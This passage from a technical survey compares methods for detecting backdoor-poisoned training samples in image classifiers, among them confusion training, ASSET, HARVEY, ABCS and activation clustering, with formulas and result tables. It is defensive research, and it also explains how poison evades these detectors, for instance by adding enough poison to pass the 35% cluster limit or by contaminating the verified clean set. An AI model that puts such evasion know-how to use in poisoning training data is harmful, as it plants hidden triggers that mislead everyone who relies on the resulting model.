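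The 80% rule removes clusters even when the data is clean, and those clusters may contain rare but legitimate traffic. Severi and colleagues therefore also measured how much each cluster's loss changed when the classifier trained on it, and flagged only unusually large drops. This raised the F1 score by up to 11 points. Both versions assume that every sample labelled "malicious" is free of the trigger, so they don't cover an attacker who can also change labels.

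## Training a model to expose poisoned samples

Attacks such as Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend weaken the features that post-hoc detectors rely on. In proactive detection, the defender counters this by controlling how a model is trained. The model is used only to separate poisoned samples from clean ones, so it doesn't have to be accurate. For example, a model that misclassifies nearly every clean frog image is still useful if it classifies frog images with the trigger patch as airplanes, the attacker's target class.

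Qi and colleagues support this argument with a short result that they call nondegradation. For fixed features $\phi$ and a fixed dataset $\tilde{D}$, let $\tilde{Q}$ be the highest TPR that any decision rule $\xi$ can reach after ordinary training $\mathcal{A}$, and let $Q^*$ be the highest TPR when the defender can also choose the training procedure $\mathcal{A}^*$. Then

$$Q^*=\max_{\xi,\,\mathcal{A}^*}\mathrm{TPR}(\phi,\mathcal{A}^*(\tilde{D}),\xi)\;\ge\;\max_{\xi}\mathrm{TPR}(\phi,\mathcal{A}(\tilde{D}),\xi)=\tilde{Q},$$

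with the same FPR limit on both sides. This is the point made earlier, that ordinary training remains an option.

Both sides of the inequality are optima that no real defender can compute. A real method uses one training procedure and one rule, and the inequality sets no minimum for how well that pair performs. It also compares training procedures only when they use the same features. If the feature is the model's predicted label, an ordinary model is a very weak baseline, because it fits almost every label in the data, clean or poisoned.

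A proactive method can do much worse than a post-hoc one. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) poisoned half of CIFAR-10 with a patch and found that confusion training missed all 25,000 poisoned images. SPECTRE, which uses an ordinary model but needs to know the poisoning rate, missed 158.

### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues' method tries to make the model forget how to classify ordinary images while it keeps the backdoor. In its basic form, the defender:

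1. trains a model on the suspect data in the ordinary way, so that it learns both the classes and the backdoor;
2. draws a random batch of images $\tilde{X}$ from the suspect data, with their supplied labels $\tilde{Y}$;
3. draws a batch $X'$ from the verified clean set and gives each image a random wrong label, written $Y^*$;
4. updates the model once to reduce a combined loss on the two batches;
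5. repeats steps 2 to 4, 6,000 times in the main experiments;
6. flags every training sample whose supplied label the model still predicts.

If $\ell$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $f$ the model, the combined loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{ct}}=\frac{\ell\big(f(\tilde{X}),\tilde{Y}\big)+(\lambda-1)\,\ell\big(f(X'),Y^*\big)}{\lambda}.$$

Qi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 20, so the mislabelled batch has 19 times the weight of the suspect one.

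For a rough calculation, suppose the model cannot distinguish ordinary photographs of frogs in the suspect data from those in the clean set. One part in 20 of the training signal then favours "frog", and the other 19 are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The loss is lowest when the model gives "frog" a probability of 5% and each other class about 10.6%. The correct label is now the least likely, so the model no longer predicts it and the defender keeps the photograph. A patched frog labelled "airplane" is different because no image in the clean set has the patch. Nothing in that set contradicts the link between the patch and "airplane", so the model can keep predicting that label.

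The same calculation shows why the random labels must exclude the true one. If they were drawn from all ten classes, "frog" would get 14.5% and every other class 9.5%. The model would still predict "frog", and the defender would flag the clean image.

The random labels change at every step so that the network can't memorise them. If they were fixed, a large network could learn both the wrong label of each image in the clean set and the supplied label of each image in the suspect data. Its predictions would then match the supplied label for every suspect image, and the rule in step 6 would flag the whole dataset.

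The clean set can be unlabelled, even though the method needs to know which labels are wrong. The model from step 1 already classifies ordinary images well, so its predictions can replace the true labels. Occasional mistakes matter little because the images will get random labels anyway.

Qi and colleagues run six rounds of training. After each of the first five, they rank the entire suspect dataset by loss and use only the samples with the lowest loss in the next round. On CIFAR-10, the later rounds use 25,000, 10,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 images. In the running example, if every poisoned image were kept, the poisoning rate would rise from 1% to 2%, 5%, 25%, 50% and 100%. With each round, the backdoor becomes easier to learn and the ordinary classes become harder. Since each ranking covers the full dataset, a poisoned image that drops out in one round can return in the next.

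At the end, the defender flags an image only if the model predicts its label and the two-group test adapted from SCAn also shows signs of an attack in that class. The second condition avoids false positives in classes without such signs. The six rounds take only about twice as long as ordinary training because most of them use little data. On CIFAR-10, the full procedure took 150 minutes.

### Results and ablations of confusion training

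The table gives average TPR and FPR over three runs. The poisoning rates come from the 2023 benchmark. The middle column shows the effect of a smaller verified clean set.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 2,000 clean images: TPR / FPR | CIFAR-10, 250 clean images: TPR / FPR | GTSRB, 2,000 clean images: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | n/a / 2.2% | n/a / 12.5% | n/a / 3.3% |
| BadNets | 100% / 1.0% | 100% / 14.4% | 100% / 0% |
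| Blend | 100% / 1.6% | 100% / 19.3% | 100% / 0.4% |
| Trojan | 100% / 1.8% | 100% / 11.0% | 100% / 0.5% |
| CL | 100% / 0.7% | 100% / 13.7% | not run |
| SIG | 100% / 0.3% | 100% / 2.0% | 100% / 0.5% |
| Dynamic | 99.8% / 1.4% | 96.2% / 15.8% | 99.2% / 1.8% |
| ISSBA | 100% / 0.7% | 99.8% / 5.4% | not run |
| WaNet | 96.5% / 0.3% | 95.6% / 10.8% | 99.6% / 0.6% |
| TaCT | 100% / 1.5% | 100% / 16.8% | 98.5% / 2.4% |
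| Adap-Patch | 96.0% / 2.8% | 84.3% / 17.2% | 94.2% / 2.6% |
| Adap-Blend | 96.2% / 3.5% | 92.7% / 21.4% | 98.3% / 1.6% |

With 2,000 clean images, the true positive rate averaged at least 94.2%, even on the three attacks that weaken the separation between poisoned and clean images in an ordinary model's features. Precision was often low. On Adap-Blend, for example, the detector flagged about 144 of the 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and about 1,745 clean ones, so 8% of the flagged images were poisoned.

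Cutting the clean set to 250 images mainly produced more false alarms. A small set represents ordinary data less well, so the random labels disrupt less of what the model has learned, and it still fits many clean images. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the defender would discard about 6,250 images for no benefit.

The method's reliability also depends on the network. Qi and colleagues had stable results with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, but with VGG16 and DenseNet121 the method often failed and results varied widely. VGG16 lacks skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers, and DenseNet121 is very deep. They suggest that both networks are harder to train and therefore less stable when the labels keep changing. They had tuned the settings separately for each network, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation. A real defender would find tuning harder because they wouldn't know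 which samples were poisoned.

This matters less than it would for a deployed model, because the defender can clean the data with one network and train another on what remains. Qi and colleagues used ResNet18 to clean ImageNet before training a much larger vision transformer. With 1% of ImageNet poisoned, confusion training caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images in three attacks, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the clean ones. They suspect that a large, varied dataset is harder to memorise during confusion training, which would leave fewer clean images that the model still fits. On malware measurements, the method caught at least 99.8% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean ones.

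All these results assume that the model can still learn the backdoor when it can no longer recognize the ordinary classes. An attacker can try to make the backdoor depend on those classes. In an all-to-all attack, the patch shifts every class to the next one, so the target label depends on the object as well as the patch. Confusion training caught 86.6% of the poisoned samples in that attack, and 83.6% when the trigger was a rotation of the image, which adds no foreign pattern. Both attacks poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10.

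Narcissus is much harder for confusion training to detect because its trigger imitates the target class. In the running example, random labels on genuine airplanes would weaken the link between airplane features and the label "airplane". This would also weaken the backdoor, which the detector needs to identify poisoned images. Pan and colleagues found that confusion training missed all 25 poisoned images when Narcissus poisoned 0.05% of CIFAR-10.

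### ASSET's opposing optimisation steps

Pan and colleagues' own method, ASSET, also uses a verified clean set to make clean and poisoned samples behave differently, but it doesn't need labels for either dataset. It works on the model's logits, the raw class scores before the model converts them to probabilities. If the logits for image $x$ are $f_1(x),\dots,f_k(x)$ and their average is $\bar{f}(x)$, their variance is

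$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{var}}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f_i(x)-\bar{f}(x)\big)^2.$$

ASSET trains a model using the variance of its class scores, which is low when the model gives all classes similar scores. Training alternates between lowering this variance on a batch from the clean set and raising it on a batch from the suspect data. Clean images in the suspect data resemble those in the clean set, so the two updates roughly cancel out for them. Poisoned images have no counterpart in the clean set, so only the second update affects them strongly. They end up with high variance, and the defender flags them.

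When the suspect data has labels, the second update raises the cross-entropy loss instead, which works faster. A clean image with ten equal class scores has a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, while a patched frog image labeled "airplane" has a loss of 6.9 once its probability of "airplane" has fallen to 0.1%. In confusion training, poisoned images are the ones with low loss, so a defender cannot use the same loss threshold for both methods.

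This simple version works poorly when poison is rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, only about one in 16 batches of 128 images contains a poisoned image, so the second update acts almost entirely on clean images. It also works poorly against attacks that take many epochs to learn, because after long training the model can memorise both datasets and give every suspect image a high loss.

Pan and colleagues therefore add an inner loop that picks out the most suspicious images in each suspect batch. They first train an ordinary model on the suspect data and use its outputs as features. They then train a very small network on these features to return 0 for images from the clean set and 1 for images from the suspect batch. Clean images in the suspect batch resemble images that the network is trained to score 0, so its outputs tend to be closest to 1 for the poisoned images. The update that raises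 the loss uses only the images with the highest outputs. The method can still work if the selection misses many poisoned images, as long as most of the images it picks are poisoned.

The next table compares ASSET with confusion training in three kinds of learning, with each method given 1,000 clean images. In transfer learning, the defender starts from a pre-trained model and fine-tunes either all its layers or only the last. Sleeper Agent and the hidden-trigger attack are clean-label attacks whose poisoned training images do not visibly contain the trigger.

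| Learning | Attack and poisoning rate | Confusion training: TPR / FPR | ASSET: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | BadNets, 5% | 99.0% / 3.7% | 99.5% / 0.6% |
| Supervised | Blend, 5% | 98.1% / 4.5% | 100% / 0% |
| Supervised | WaNet, 10% | 95.8% / 2.6% | 90.7% / 8.1% |
| Supervised | ISSBA, 1% | 96.6% / 4.4% | 95.6% / 0.4% |
| Supervised | CL, 1% | 100% / 9.0% | 96.2% / 0.8% |
| Supervised | Sleeper Agent, 1% | 95.2% / 5.4% | 96.6% / 0.4% |
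| Supervised | Narcissus, 0.05% | 0% / 5.5% | 92.0% / 0.3% |
| Self-supervised | Checkerboard, 5% | not applicable | 91.5% / 0.7% |
| Self-supervised | Coloured square, 5% | not applicable | 96.0% / 0.3% |
| Self-supervised | CTRL, 1% | not applicable | 97.4% / 0.7% |
| Transfer, all layers | BadNets, 20% | 94.6% / 10.4% | 98.7% / 1.0% |
| Transfer, all layers | Sleeper Agent, 5% | 78.0% / 7.2% | 95.2% / 0.5% |
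| Transfer, last layer | Blend, 20% | 0% / 0% | 99.2% / 0.1% |
| Transfer, last layer | Hidden trigger, 5% | 82.4% / 3.5% | 95.6% / 0.3% |

In ordinary supervised learning, ASSET and confusion training had similar detection rates except on Narcissus. ASSET caught 23 of the 25 Narcissus images and flagged about 170 clean ones, so roughly 12% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Its weakest result was on WaNet, where confusion training did better on both measures.

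ASSET's advantage is larger outside supervised learning. Confusion training compares the model's predictions with labels, so it cannot run on unlabelled data. Pan and colleagues adapted five other detectors to self-supervised learning, and none caught more than 26% of the poisoned samples on average. But the checkerboard and coloured-square attacks barely worked, so catching their samples prevented little harm, and the CTRL attack is a more useful test.

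Transfer learning makes detection harder for methods that use an ordinary model's features. A pre-trained model already has strong features for ordinary objects, and Pan and colleagues found that the features of clean and poisoned images overlap more after fine-tuning than after training from scratch. When they trained only the last layer on data poisoned with the Blend attack, confusion training flagged nothing.

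Every setting in the table contains poison. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, ASSET had the 37% false positive rate mentioned earlier, probably because of its inner loop. If the loop selects the most unusual images in a clean batch, the next update raises their loss, and repeated updates could separate them from the rest even though none are poisoned. A defender who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned should therefore run ASSET on trusted data of the same kind before acting on its flags.

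### Isolating poisoned samples by loss

Other methods need no verified clean set. They assume that a model learns the link between trigger and label more easily than it learns the ordinary classes, so poisoned samples soon have a low loss.

Li and co-workers built anti-backdoor learning (ABL) on this assumption in 2021. Their aim was to train a clean model directly on poisoned data, and they isolated suspicious samples as a first step. For a sample with loss $\ell$, they minimise

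$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell.$$

While $\ell$ is above the threshold $\gamma$, training lowers it as usual. Once $\ell$ falls below $\gamma$, the sign changes and training pushes it back up. This limits how closely the model fits ordinary samples early on, so the samples it learns quickly stand out. After 20 epochs, ABL isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. It then trains on the rest and finally reverses training on the isolated samples to remove the backdoor.

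ABL does not need to find all the poisoned samples, so it is a weak detector by itself. When Pan and colleagues adapted it to flag samples, it caught 85.4% of the poisoned samples in a patch attack, 28.1% in WaNet and none in Narcissus. The last two results fit Gao and colleagues' finding that poisoned samples do not always have a low loss.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, keep the assumption but try to strengthen the signal. Their method, HARVEY, trains a reference model to recognise poisoned samples, whereas several earlier defences trained one to recognise clean samples. The backdoor is easier to learn than ordinary image classification, so even a small network can learn it well.

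HARVEY first trains a model on all the suspect data for 20 epochs and places the half with the lowest loss in a suspicious set. It then trains a new reference model over 20 rounds. In each round, the model learns from suspicious samples for ten epochs and then unlearns the apparently clean ones for one epoch. HARVEY recalculates the loss of every sample, divides the dataset again and uses the lowest-loss half of the suspicious set in the next round. It also adds a few samples if a class would otherwise disappear from training.

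By the end, the reference model is so specialised that it also fits most genuine airplane images when "airplane" is the target class. Deleting the whole suspicious set would remove nearly all of them. HARVEY therefore uses the first-round reference model, which can still distinguish genuine airplane images from patched ones, to recover clean samples.

The method divides samples with a measure called reverse cross-entropy. If $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the supplied label, and $C$ is a constant, the loss is

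$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RCE}}=C\,(1-p_y).$$

HARVEY flags samples with a loss below $C/2$, which are those whose supplied label has a probability above 50%. Zhao and Wressnegger report that ordinary cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, separated the samples less well. But both losses fall as $p_y$ rises, so they rank samples in the same order. The comparison used a threshold of 5.0 for cross-entropy, which flags every sample with a probability above 0.7% and would therefore include many clean ones. A threshold of 0.69 would reproduce HARVEY's split, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of a poor threshold.

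Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against six attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, and it caught between 98.5% and 100% of the poisoned images. Between 56% and 75% of the flagged images were poisoned, which implies false positive rates of roughly 3% to 9%. Isolating the samples took about as long as one ordinary training run. HARVEY needed both kinds of training for this result, because without the unlearning step, too many clean images influenced the reference model and the split between poisoned and clean images became less accurate.

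These tests used far more poison than the 2023 benchmark. Five of the six attacks poisoned 10% of the data, over 30 times the rate in most of Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. At that rate, the patched images would make up about half of the target class. Zhao and Wressnegger also report success at lower rates, but the method relies on a strong backdoor, so very rare poison deserves more testing.

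HARVEY was also tested on a dataset partly filled with copies of one airplane photograph, which were meant to mislead it. The copies are as easy to learn as a trigger, so the reference model might have specialised in them instead. HARVEY still removed nearly all the poisoned images, but it also discarded more clean ones.

Adap-Blend was a more serious problem for HARVEY. Zhao and Wressnegger later compared defenses in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* and found that Adap-Blend still had an attack success rate of at least 50% on CIFAR-10 after HARVEY was applied. Adap-Blend's cover samples make the backdoor harder to learn, which undermines the assumption the reference model depends on.

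They presented an alternative, ABCS, at the ICML conference in 2026. It searches for a coreset instead of trying to divide the data precisely. A coreset is a smaller training set that is still informative enough to produce an accurate model. If it contains little poison, the defender doesn't have to decide whether each rejected sample is poisoned.

ABCS selects samples that the model remains uncertain about. After a warm-up period, it trains on the suspect data for one epoch at a time and measures the entropy of the prediction for each sample. It sums each sample's entropy across epochs and keeps the samples with the highest totals. A patched image that the model learns quickly will have low entropy in most epochs, so its total stays low even if one measurement is unusual. In each epoch, ABCS also makes the model partly unlearn the high-entropy samples, which keeps their predictions uncertain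 and widens the gap between their totals and those of the patched images.

In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests on CIFAR-10, ABCS kept the attack success rate below 50% and the drop in accuracy below five percentage points against all eight attacks, including Adap-Blend. Those limits are loose, since a backdoor that works on 40% of triggered images is still dangerous. The tests did not include Narcissus, whose poisoned images often have a high loss. If the model's predictions on those images are also uncertain, a rule that favors uncertain samples could select them.

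ABCS is, by design, a very imprecise detector. One of its settings keeps 40% of the data. In the running example, that setting would reject 30,000 images, of which at most 500 (1.7%) could be poisoned. This may be acceptable to a team that only wants a safe training set, but it is of little use for finding the trigger or tracing the contributor who supplied it.

### When the verified clean set is wrong

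Confusion training and ASSET rely on the clean set to define ordinary data, so a poisoned image in that set can make the model less able to expose the samples that the defender is looking for.

If a few patched frog images get into the clean set for confusion training, the ordinary model from step 1 predicts "airplane" for them. The method treats that prediction as their true label and gives them random labels from the other nine classes, with 19 times the normal weight. The model being trained then learns not to predict "airplane" for patched images, which is the opposite of what detection requires.

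The earlier calculation shows roughly how few images this takes. In the running example, patched images labelled "airplane" make up 1% of the suspect data. If a share $r$ of the clean set is patched, each of the other nine classes receives a weight of $19r/9$ for patched images, while "airplane" receives 0.01. The other classes overtake it when $r$ exceeds about 0.47%, which takes ten images in a clean set of 2,000. The actual number would depend on how long training lasts and how much poison survives into the later rounds, but the estimate agrees with the failures below 1% contamination in the study by Zeng and co-workers.

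ASSET is similarly weakened if its clean set contains patched images. The update that flattens the class scores would apply to those images too, partly canceling the update meant to expose patched images in the suspect data. The small network in the inner loop would also learn to treat the patch as a sign of clean data.

A clean set can also be unrepresentative, even if it contains no poison. Qi and colleagues suggest that defenders could take and label their own photographs. If all the airplanes in those photographs were parked at one airport, the random labels might barely affect how the model classifies airplanes in flight. Confusion training would then flag images of airplanes in flight because the model would still classify them correctly. ASSET could flag them too, because nothing in the clean set would offset the update that raises their loss.

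The published results do not reflect this problem because both groups of researchers took their clean images from the test split of the same dataset, which matched the ordinary training data about as closely as possible. A team that uses its own photographs should expect more false positives than the tables show, even with 2,000 images.

Choosing images at random from the suspect data would solve the mismatch but bring in poisoned images. In the running example, a random sample of 1,000 images would contain about ten poisoned ones, and the chance of it containing none is less than one in 20,000. Inspecting the sample by eye would not reliably help, because the annotators in the same study missed many altered images.

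Zeng and co-workers proposed Meta-Sift in that study as an automated way to select a small clean subset from poisoned data. Qi and colleagues cite it as evidence that defenders can obtain a clean set without an outside source. The task is easier than full detection because the method can reject most of the dataset. To supply 1,000 images in the running example, it would need to recognise only about 2% of the 49,500 clean ones, but even a handful of mistakes could be too many. Selecting only the most typical images may also exclude unusual clean images along with the poison, and a detector whose clean set lacks those images is more likely to flag them as poisoned.

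## Setting the rule that flags a sample

A score ranks samples by how suspicious they look, but the defender still has to decide where to set the cutoff without knowing how many samples are poisoned, if any. A rule that suits one poisoning rate can delete thousands of clean samples at another, or flag nothing.

### Quotas, cut-offs and cluster sizes

The detectors in the 2023 benchmark use quite different rules. Qi and colleagues also ran them on unpoisoned data, where every flag is a mistake. The table gives the results for seven of the detectors. A model trained on all of unpoisoned CIFAR-10 was 94.1% accurate.

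| Detector | What it flags | FPR, unpoisoned CIFAR-10 | Accuracy after retraining, CIFAR-10 | FPR, unpoisoned GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | The highest scores in every class, up to a quota | 15.0% | 91.3% | 39.1% |
| SPECTRE | The highest scores, up to the same quota, in the half of the classes with the highest QUE scores | 7.5% | 92.0% | 3.1% |
| Activation clustering | Any cluster smaller than 35% of its class | 3.5% | 91.6% | 7.1% |
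| SCAn | The suspect group in any class whose two-group score exceeds $e$ (about 2.72) | 2.4% | 92.8% | 2.1% |
| STRIP | The lowest entropies, with a threshold set for an FPR of 10% | 10.3% | 92.8% | 11.0% |
| Frequency scan | Images that a pre-trained classifier calls "manipulated" | 0.8% | 93.7% | 34.4% |
| Confusion training | Samples whose label the model still predicts, in suspicious classes only | 2.2% | 92.2% | 3.3% |

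A quota removes the same number of samples however ordinary their scores are. Spectral signatures takes one and a half times the assumed number of poisoned samples from each class, up to half of the class. If $\hat p$ is the assumed poisoning rate and $K$ is the number of classes searched, the share of the dataset removed is

$$1.5\,\hat p\,K.$$

With $\hat p$ at 1%, this gives 15.0% for ten classes and 7.5% for five, which exactly match the figures for spectral signatures and SPECTRE. Qi and colleagues don't state what rate they assumed for the unpoisoned data. If it was 1%, the two figures measure only the quota and not the quality of the scores. On CIFAR-100, the same assumption would allow 750 removals from each class of 500, so the half-class cap would apply and spectral signatures would delete half of the dataset.

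Assuming too little poison instead leaves poisoned images in the training set. In the running example, a defender who assumed a rate of 0.3% would remove 225 images from the airplane class. Even with a perfect ranking, this would remove only 45% of the 500 poisoned images.

The false positive rate also doesn't fully determine how much accuracy the defender loses. Activation clustering removed a third as many clean images as STRIP but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, compared with 1.3 for STRIP. This is probably because a cluster contains similar images from one class, so deleting it can remove most examples of one type of airplane. STRIP's mistakes may be spread more evenly.

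### Base rates

Suppose a dataset has one million samples, of which 1,000 are poisoned, and a detector has a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 2%. It flags 960 of the poisoned samples and 19,980 of the 999,000 clean ones. Only 960 of the 20,940 flagged samples are poisoned, a precision of 4.6%.

In general, if $\pi$ is the poisoning rate, $t$ the TPR and $f$ the FPR, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

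In this example, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.096% for half of the flags to be correct. Raising the TPR from 96% to 100% would increase precision only slightly, to 4.8%.

If only 4.6% of the flagged samples are poisoned, whether the rule is acceptable depends on what the defender does with the flags. Deleting all the flagged samples removes about 2% of the data, which a large dataset can probably spare. Checking them by hand at ten seconds each would take 58 hours. Accusing their contributors would be wrong about 95% of the time. The share of flagged samples that are poisoned can be even lower for web-scale text, where poison may be a much smaller part of the data.

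### Searching only the target class

One way to raise precision is to find the target class first and flag samples only there. Suppose the million samples fall into 100 classes of 10,000, and one class contains all 1,000 poisoned samples. In that class, the same detector flags 960 poisoned samples and 180 of the 9,000 clean ones, so its precision is 84%. Precision rises because the detector no longer flags clean samples in the other 99 classes, although it is no better at judging individual samples.

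Confusion training uses the two-group test described earlier to choose classes. For each class, it compares the samples whose label the model still predicts with the rest. If $N_0$ and $N_1$ are normal distributions fitted to the two groups $S_0$ and $S_1$, and $N$ is one fitted to the whole class $S$, the test statistic is

$$L=\left(\frac{\prod_{s\in S_0}N_0(s)\,\prod_{s\in S_1}N_1(s)}{\prod_{s\in S}N(s)}\right)^{1/|S|}.$$

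The defender searches a class only if $L$ exceeds 2. The root makes this test strict, because in a class of 5,000 samples the total likelihood must rise by a factor of more than $2^{5000}$. An ordinary significance test requires far less evidence and would probably mark many clean classes that contain natural subgroups.

A simple case shows how large a difference the threshold requires. Suppose the groups have the same spread $\sigma$ and differ only along one direction, where their averages are $D$ apart. With contamination $e$, and a split that matches the poison exactly,

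$$L=\sqrt{1+e(1-e)\,D^2/\sigma^2}.$$

For $L$ to exceed 2, $D$ must be more than about $6\sigma$ at the running example's 9.1% contamination and more than about $10\sigma$ at 2.9%. Confusion training can produce a gap this large, but the same threshold might miss the target class if the features came from an ordinary model.

Missing the target class at this stage means missing every poisoned sample in it. This may be why SPECTRE detected none of the WaNet samples in the traffic-sign data. Searching half of the classes, as SPECTRE does, lowers that risk but also loses much of the gain in precision. If the attack shifts every class's label to the next, every class is a target and none can be excluded.

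### A 35% limit on cluster size

Activation clustering needs its own rule because k-means splits every class in two, including the clean ones. In a single-author preprint from September 2026, Tamang tested a common rule that flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class. Tamang also tested whether combining this rule with spectral signatures works better than using either alone.

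The experiments use aegis-scan, an eight-stage open-source tool. Stage two plants the trigger and records which images it altered. The tool then trains a small network and extracts its activations. Stages five and six run the two detectors and combine their results without access to the record. Stage seven compares the results with the record, and stage eight writes a report for security and compliance teams.

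For each image $i$, the tool converts the spectral score to a percentile rank $\hat s_i$ within the class, from 0 to 1. It also reduces the activations to ten dimensions and runs k-means. The flag $f_i$ is 1 if the image belongs to a smaller cluster that passes the 35% rule, and 0 otherwise. The combined score is

$$g_i=\tfrac12\hat s_i+\tfrac12 f_i.$$

An image that clustering flags scores at least 0.5, and any other image scores at most 0.5. Clustering therefore determines which group ranks higher, and the spectral score mainly orders the images within each group.

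Tamang tested the tool on CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a set of 4,708 small chest X-rays labeled pneumonia or normal. Each dataset was tested at poisoning rates of 0%, 1%, 5% and 10%, with five random seeds per rate, for 40 runs in total. The table gives the averages for the poisoned runs. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Target-class contamination | ASR | Spectral AUROC | Clustering TPR | Combined AUROC |
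|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 16.2% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 28.0% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33.3% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50.0% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

The combined score did well in every row but the last, where both detectors failed while the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images. Tamang concludes only that the combination beat spectral signatures alone on the X-rays. Tamang never compares the combined score with clustering on the same measure, and since clustering largely determines the ranking, it probably accounts for most of the combined score's success.

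#### How percentile ranks lower the spectral scores

The spectral AUROC falls steadily as contamination rises. On the X-rays, most of this fall comes from ranking images within each class, though Tamang does not give the arithmetic. At a poisoning rate of 5%, poisoned images make up 16.2% of the target class. Even if they all outscored the clean images in that class and filled the top 16.2% of its ranks, the top 16.2% of the other class, about 530 clean images, would rank just as high.

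The best possible AUROC is therefore 0.941, and Tamang measured 0.940. At 1% and 10%, the maximums are 0.986 and 0.900, and Tamang measured 0.986 and 0.894. The spectral scores must have separated the target class almost perfectly on the X-rays, but the conversion to ranks hid this by giving every class the same share of high scores. In one run with an AUROC of 0.941, flagging the 235 highest-ranked images would have caught only 31.1% of the 235 poisoned ones.

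On CIFAR-10, the ceilings are 0.959, 0.851 and 0.778. The first two are slightly above the measured values, but the third is far above the measured 0.545, so ranking alone can't explain the last row.

#### What Tamang confirmed about the failure

At 10% poisoning, the CIFAR-10 target class contained 5,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned images. Tamang compared the saved flags with the record of altered images and found that clustering had flagged none of the 50,000 images in any class or with any seed. Because every clustering flag $f_i$ is zero, the combined score $g_i$ is half the spectral rank, so the combined AUROC equals the spectral AUROC.

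Tamang suggests that k-means split the target class roughly in half, which put the smaller cluster above the 35% limit. This fits the results, but the study did not inspect the clusters, so it's unclear whether they separated poisoned images from clean ones. The X-ray results offer some indirect support, since at 28.0% contamination clustering flagged 466 to 471 of the 471 poisoned images in each run, with no false positives.

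The spectral signatures method does not use the 35% limit, and Tamang does not explain why the method failed. The two-group calculation given earlier may explain the failure, because it gives poisoned and clean images equal scores at 50% contamination.

If the proposed explanation is right, an attacker can defeat the limit by adding more poison. Let $q$ be the target class's original share of the dataset and $p$ the poisoning rate. Contamination is $p/(q+p)$, which passes 35% when $p$ exceeds about $0.54q$. That is about 2,700 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and about 270 in CIFAR-100, where classes are a tenth of the size. Tamang's 5% setting in CIFAR-10 used 2,500, just within the limit.

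Above 65% contamination, as in the CIFAR-100 attack described earlier, the clean images are the smaller group and fall under the limit. A defender who separated the two groups perfectly would then delete the clean images and keep the poisoned ones.

#### False alarms on clean data

Clustering flagged nothing in any of the five runs on unpoisoned X-rays. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it flagged nothing in three runs, but 1,731 images (3.46%) in one and 1,499 (3.00%) in another. The runs differed only in their random seed, and Tamang has no confirmed explanation for the difference.

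The false-positive counts of 1,731 and 1,499 could each come from a single wrongly flagged cluster. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, so 1,731 is 34.6% of a class, just under the limit, and 1,499 is 30.0%. A natural subgroup, such as airplanes against a blue sky, could form a cluster of that size. Because the rule flags a whole cluster or none of it, a small change in training can turn zero false positives into more than a thousand. A defender could retrain with several seeds and treat a class as suspicious only if it is flagged repeatedly.

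These results cover one patch trigger and one small network. One X-ray run at 10% poisoning had an accuracy of only 46.8%, lower than the 64.2% from always answering "pneumonia". Tamang kept that run in the averages and does not know the cause.

In the tool's own report on one X-ray run, the headline detection rate is 100% "when flagging exactly as many samples as were actually poisoned". Tamang points out that only someone who planted the poison would know that number. A real defender would still have to guess how many samples to flag.

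### Requiring two detectors to agree

Aegis-scan has a stricter option that flags an image only if clustering flags it and its spectral rank is in the top 10% of its class. Requiring both tests to agree can't raise recall (also called TPR) above that of either test alone, because the rule misses any poison that either test misses. It can't add false positives either, but precision may rise or fall depending on which flags it removes.

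In the one run for which Tamang reports both results, clustering alone caught all 235 poisoned X-rays with no false positives. Requiring agreement reduced this to 145, or 61.7%, with no gain in precision. The 10% cut-off accounts for the whole loss, because the target class had 1,449 images and only 145 could be in its top 10%. The cut-off limits how many samples can be flagged, however many are poisoned. On CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, it would cap recall at 30%.

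Requiring two detectors to agree is more useful when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose both have the TPR of 96% and FPR of 2% from the base-rate example, and their errors are independent. A rule that requires both to flag a sample catches about 922 of the 1,000 poisoned samples and 400 of the 999,000 clean ones, so precision rises from 4.6% to about 70%. If both detectors flag exactly the same clean samples, requiring agreement removes none of the false alarms.

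Spectral signatures and activation clustering are unlikely to make independent mistakes. In Tamang's study, they use the same activations from the same model, and both assume that poisoned samples are a minority of their class, which is no longer true at 50% contamination. Both methods also missed nearly all of the Adap-Patch images on CIFAR-10 in the 2023 benchmark.

To catch more poison, a defender can instead flag any sample that either detector flags. This works best when the detectors use different evidence. On CIFAR-10, the frequency scan reached a TPR of 80% on seven of the benchmark's eleven attacks, and activation clustering did so on four. On each attack, the combination's TPR is at least as high as the better detector's, so it would reach 80% on at least nine attacks. Its FPR on unpoisoned data would be at most 4.3%, the sum of the two detectors' rates. The combination might still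 miss Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend.

### Testing what a cluster does to the model

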